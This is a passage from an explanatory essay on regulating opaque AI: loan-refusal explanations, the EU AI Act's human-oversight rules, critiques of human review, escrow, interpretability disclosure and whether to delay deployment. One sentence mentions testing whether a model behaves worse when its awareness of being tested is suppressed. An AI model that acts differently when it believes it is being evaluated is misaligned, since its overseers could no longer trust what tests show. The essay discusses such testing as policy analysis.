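One method the commentary accepts is to compare an applicant's points on each factor with the average among people who only just qualified. The bank's network described earlier added 0.01 to an applicant's risk score for each percentage point of her debt-to-income ratio and 0.5 for a recent move. Suppose people who only just qualified averaged 0.52 points for debt and 0.05 for recent moves. An applicant with a 30% debt-to-income ratio and a recent move gets 0.30 and 0.50. Her debt added less risk than their average and her move added much more, so the bank should give "length of residence"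 as its reason.

This method assumes that the bank can divide a score into a share for each factor, which is possible here because the rule adds two numbers. In a real neural network, the effect of one factor may depend on all the others, and different ways of dividing the score can give different reasons. The bank would also have to rely on a post hoc explanation, such as the earlier one that named debt as the only factor. With an explanation like that, the bank would send the applicant a prompt and specific notice that was wrong, and would break the law without either of them knowing.

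### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The AI Act's rules on human oversight cover high-risk systems, such as those that score borrowers, rank job applicants or help decide who receives public benefits. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU amended the Act that summer, after the approval reported in EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). They will now apply to these uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products already covered by other safety laws from 2 August 2028. The Act's basic structure is otherwise intact, according to a legal briefing published by EACCNY, the European American Chamber of Commerce in New York.

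Most systems already in use when the rules take effect will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A bank that installs its network in 2027 may therefore avoid the duties for years, which gives it a reason to adopt the network sooner.

Article 13 requires the developer to design the system so that the organisations using it can interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state how accurate it is, when it may foreseeably cause harm and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. This mostly helps users predict when the system will be wrong, and does not require anyone to understand its internal workings. But developers can only warn about problems they know of or can foresee, so instructions written before a new housing district opened would not mention that the network misjudged its residents.

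Article 14 requires the developer to make it possible for the people overseeing the system to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it safely

A developer can easily provide an override and a stop button, but making someone notice an error is much harder. The developer can warn users on screen about automation bias, but in experiments doctors accepted planted errors even after 20 hours of training on AI. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other physical traits, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control. The second check helps only if the two people do not make the same mistake.

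Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it appears dangerous, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. The Act does not set a minimum time for reviewing a case or the share of errors an overseer should catch.

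### Green's case against relying on overseers

In 2022, Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms. Some restricted fully automated decisions, while others required that officials be free to overrule the algorithm or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green argued that people could not provide the oversight these policies required. He also argued that the policies caused harm by making faulty algorithms look safe, and by letting agencies and software companies shift the blame to the staff who were supposed to catch the errors.

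He more recently told the *Financial Times* that overseers work to a tight schedule and have many cases to review (quoted in the Ford School's *In the Media*, 2025). An officer who must check 200 refusals in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each.

A 2025 study of lending and hiring by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre supports Green's first argument. In an experiment, 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow recommendations from an AI that discriminated as from one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness, which suggests that some would need clearer instructions as well as better information about the AI.

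His second argument is more serious but harder to prove. Oversight that fails to catch errors wastes the overseers' time. If a government also approved a system only because of that oversight, people would be worse off than if nobody had proposed it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American government, with support from the White House and new state laws. This shows that the idea is popular, but not how many systems governments would have rejected without it.

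European privacy law has a related weakness. Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so a bank might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every refusal. Under EU regulators' guidelines, this works only if the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data. But a regulator who sees only the employee's signature cannot tell whether she considered the data.

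Green would require an agency to show, before adopting an algorithm, that using one is appropriate and that there is evidence its form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency would need approval to go ahead.

### When oversight can work

*Humans in the Loop* (2023) accepts that carelessly adding a person to an automated process does little good, but argues that lawmakers should regulate the person and the machine together as one system. It draws on human factors engineering, the study of how people work with equipment such as aircraft controls. If pilots kept missing a warning light, an engineer in that field would change the cockpit before blaming them. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban (2025), in *Rethinking the Loop*, address the same problem in public benefits and want human oversight to cover the whole system.

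An overseer at a bank would at least need enough time to study a refusal and the authority to reverse it without risking her job. The employees in the nH Predict lawsuit allegedly lacked that authority. She would also need information the network did not have, such as a record of rent paid on time at the applicant's last address. If she sees only the network's score and the application form it used, she has little basis for disagreeing.

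The bank would also have to measure how well she judges refusals, not just how often she overrules the network. Suppose it tests her with planted errors and finds that she catches 40% of wrong refusals but reverses 5% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 refusals, 50 of them wrong, she would correct 20 and mistakenly reverse about 48. Her override rate of nearly 7% might reassure a regulator, but she would miss most of the errors, and most of her reversals would be mistakes.

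Green and his critics would both have to test whether oversight works, so they disagree less than they seem to. A sensible rule would give an organisation credit for human oversight only if it could produce results from such tests, and would otherwise treat its system as fully automated. Testing would be expensive for small organisations, though they could share tests with others that use the same software.

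### Records, escrow and disclosure

Laws on explanation and oversight mostly help one person at a time. Zittrain's public "balance sheet" of intellectual debt would instead record where organisations rely on answers that nobody can explain, so that researchers could decide which to investigate first. He would want to know about a program that predicts people's health, but would not worry about one that invents pizza recipes, because the stakes are low.

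The AI Act will create part of such a record. Developers of most high-risk systems, and public bodies that use them, will have to register them in a mostly public EU database. Private companies that only use a system do not have to register. A borrower could therefore look up a credit-scoring product but might not find out whether her bank uses it.

Zittrain also suggests that once enough people use a system, its owner should place its data and algorithms in escrow, meaning that a third party would keep a copy. He compares this to patents, which inventors get in return for publishing how their inventions work. With escrow, approved researchers could test a system without its owner's cooperation. This kind of access, which exposed the bias in the American health algorithm, could become routine. But the copies would contain private information about borrowers or patients and would give hackers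 another target. A company that retrained its model every few weeks would also need to deposit a new copy each time.

Amodei thinks it is too early to require companies to inspect the inner workings of the most advanced models, because it is not clear what a law should tell them to do. He would instead require them to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and the public could see which were behaving more responsibly. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, though it does not specifically require interpretability tests.

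Amodei is right about a general requirement, since an inspection that finds nothing is only weak evidence that a model is safe. But a regulator might already be able to require developers to report whether a model behaves worse when they suppress its recognition that it is being tested, as Anthropic did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The danger is that companies would treat one measurable check as proof of safety.

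### Paying for understanding

Governments can also use public money to encourage research. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), recommends grants, prizes and tax credits. It also recommends research agreements in which government agencies test AI systems for security weaknesses and interpretability researchers help fix them.

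FAS also proposes that federal agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes work, by counting a lack of understanding as part of a system's cost. Suppose an agency can buy an opaque system for $10 million or a more interpretable one for $11 million. If it thinks the opaque system is 5 percentage points more likely to have a hidden fault that would cost $40 million, it should add $2 million to that system's price and buy the more interpretable one. But nobody knows how to estimate that difference in risk. In its memo, FAS acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is difficult and hopes research will make it easier.

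Until then, the preference would work best for simple tasks, where an agency could choose a short list of rules over a neural network. If an agency were choosing between two large language models, a supplier could win by publishing more interpretability research, even if this did not make its model any safer.

The memo's main argument is that better understanding would let the government adopt AI sooner. It cites a national commission's warning that systems which seem unreliable will "stall out" because leaders, staff and the public will reject them. If that is right, opacity already slows adoption in some areas, which counts against premise 2. Progress in interpretability could then also lead people to use AI for more dangerous work, exposing them to any faults the research had missed.

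### Whether to wait

Some people want to slow AI development until understanding improves. In March 2023, an open letter organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but they carried on. The letter also urged developers to make existing systems safer and easier to interpret.

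Amodei thinks competition with China makes any slowdown nearly impossible unless democracies have a clear lead. He estimates that effective export controls on chips could give them a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. Even two full years would only narrow, not close, the gap of three to nine years that his own figures imply. The controls would also slow only China, so someone would still have to persuade the leading American companies, including his own, to give up part of their lead.

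Delaying release can also do harm. Suppose a diagnostic program would save 200 lives a year, but has a 10% chance of containing a hidden fault that would kill 1,000 people before anyone noticed. Studying the program for a year would give researchers an even chance of finding the fault if it exists. Waiting would then prevent 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 50 deaths on average, but 200 people would die for lack of the program, so hospitals should not wait. On average, waiting would save more lives than it lost only if the fault killed more than 4,000 people. If it killed 10,000, for example, waiting would prevent 500 deaths on average.

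The chance that an opaque system has a fault and the chance of finding it are both guesses. People harmed by a delayed release are also easy to neglect, because an inquiry may identify the patients killed by a faulty program but not those who died because their hospital did not have the program yet.

Hospitals could introduce the program gradually instead of waiting or using it everywhere at once. If 5% of hospitals used it for the first year, it would save about 10 lives, and the worst fault would kill about 500 people instead of 10,000. Doctors would also learn how the program performs with real patients. This approach works less well for a language model that anyone can download, because its developer cannot recall the copies if someone discovers a fault. The case for waiting is therefore strongest when a mistake could be very large or impossible to reverse, and when researchers have a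 realistic plan for using the time.

### One refused loan under each rule

The woman the bank refused because she had moved six months earlier would learn something different under each of these rules. Suppose she lives in the new housing district, where most people have moved recently and are reliable borrowers.

If the bank is in the EU, she can ask for an explanation under the GDPR. The bank might tell her that she would have got the loan after 12 months at her address. It could just as truthfully say that she would have got it with debts below 10% of her income, which would be much harder for her to achieve. The CJEU's ruling does not settle which of these changes the bank must mention. In the United States, the bank might give only "length of residence" as its reason. She would not find out in either case that the bank had refused her neighbours for the same reason, or that the reason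 poorly predicted whether they would repay.

An officer with enough time and a record of the applicant's past rent payments might reverse the refusal. That would help this applicant but not her neighbours, unless the officer also compared refusals across districts. The officer might then notice a sudden rise in refusals in the new district, but could not tell from the refusals alone whether the network was wrong or the newcomers were bad risks.

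Tests before release could not have included the district's residents, because nobody lived there yet. If the bank had placed its network in escrow, a researcher could have changed the moving date on some applications and seen how much it affected the result. But the bank's old records would have seemed to justify the rule.

The bank would have to lend to some of the people its network rejects to find out that the rule is wrong for this district. None of these laws requires this, though a regulator could make it a condition of using an opaque model. Lending $10,000 each to 50 randomly chosen applicants from the district would put at most $500,000 at risk. If 47 of them repaid, the bank would have good reason to stop refusing the rest.
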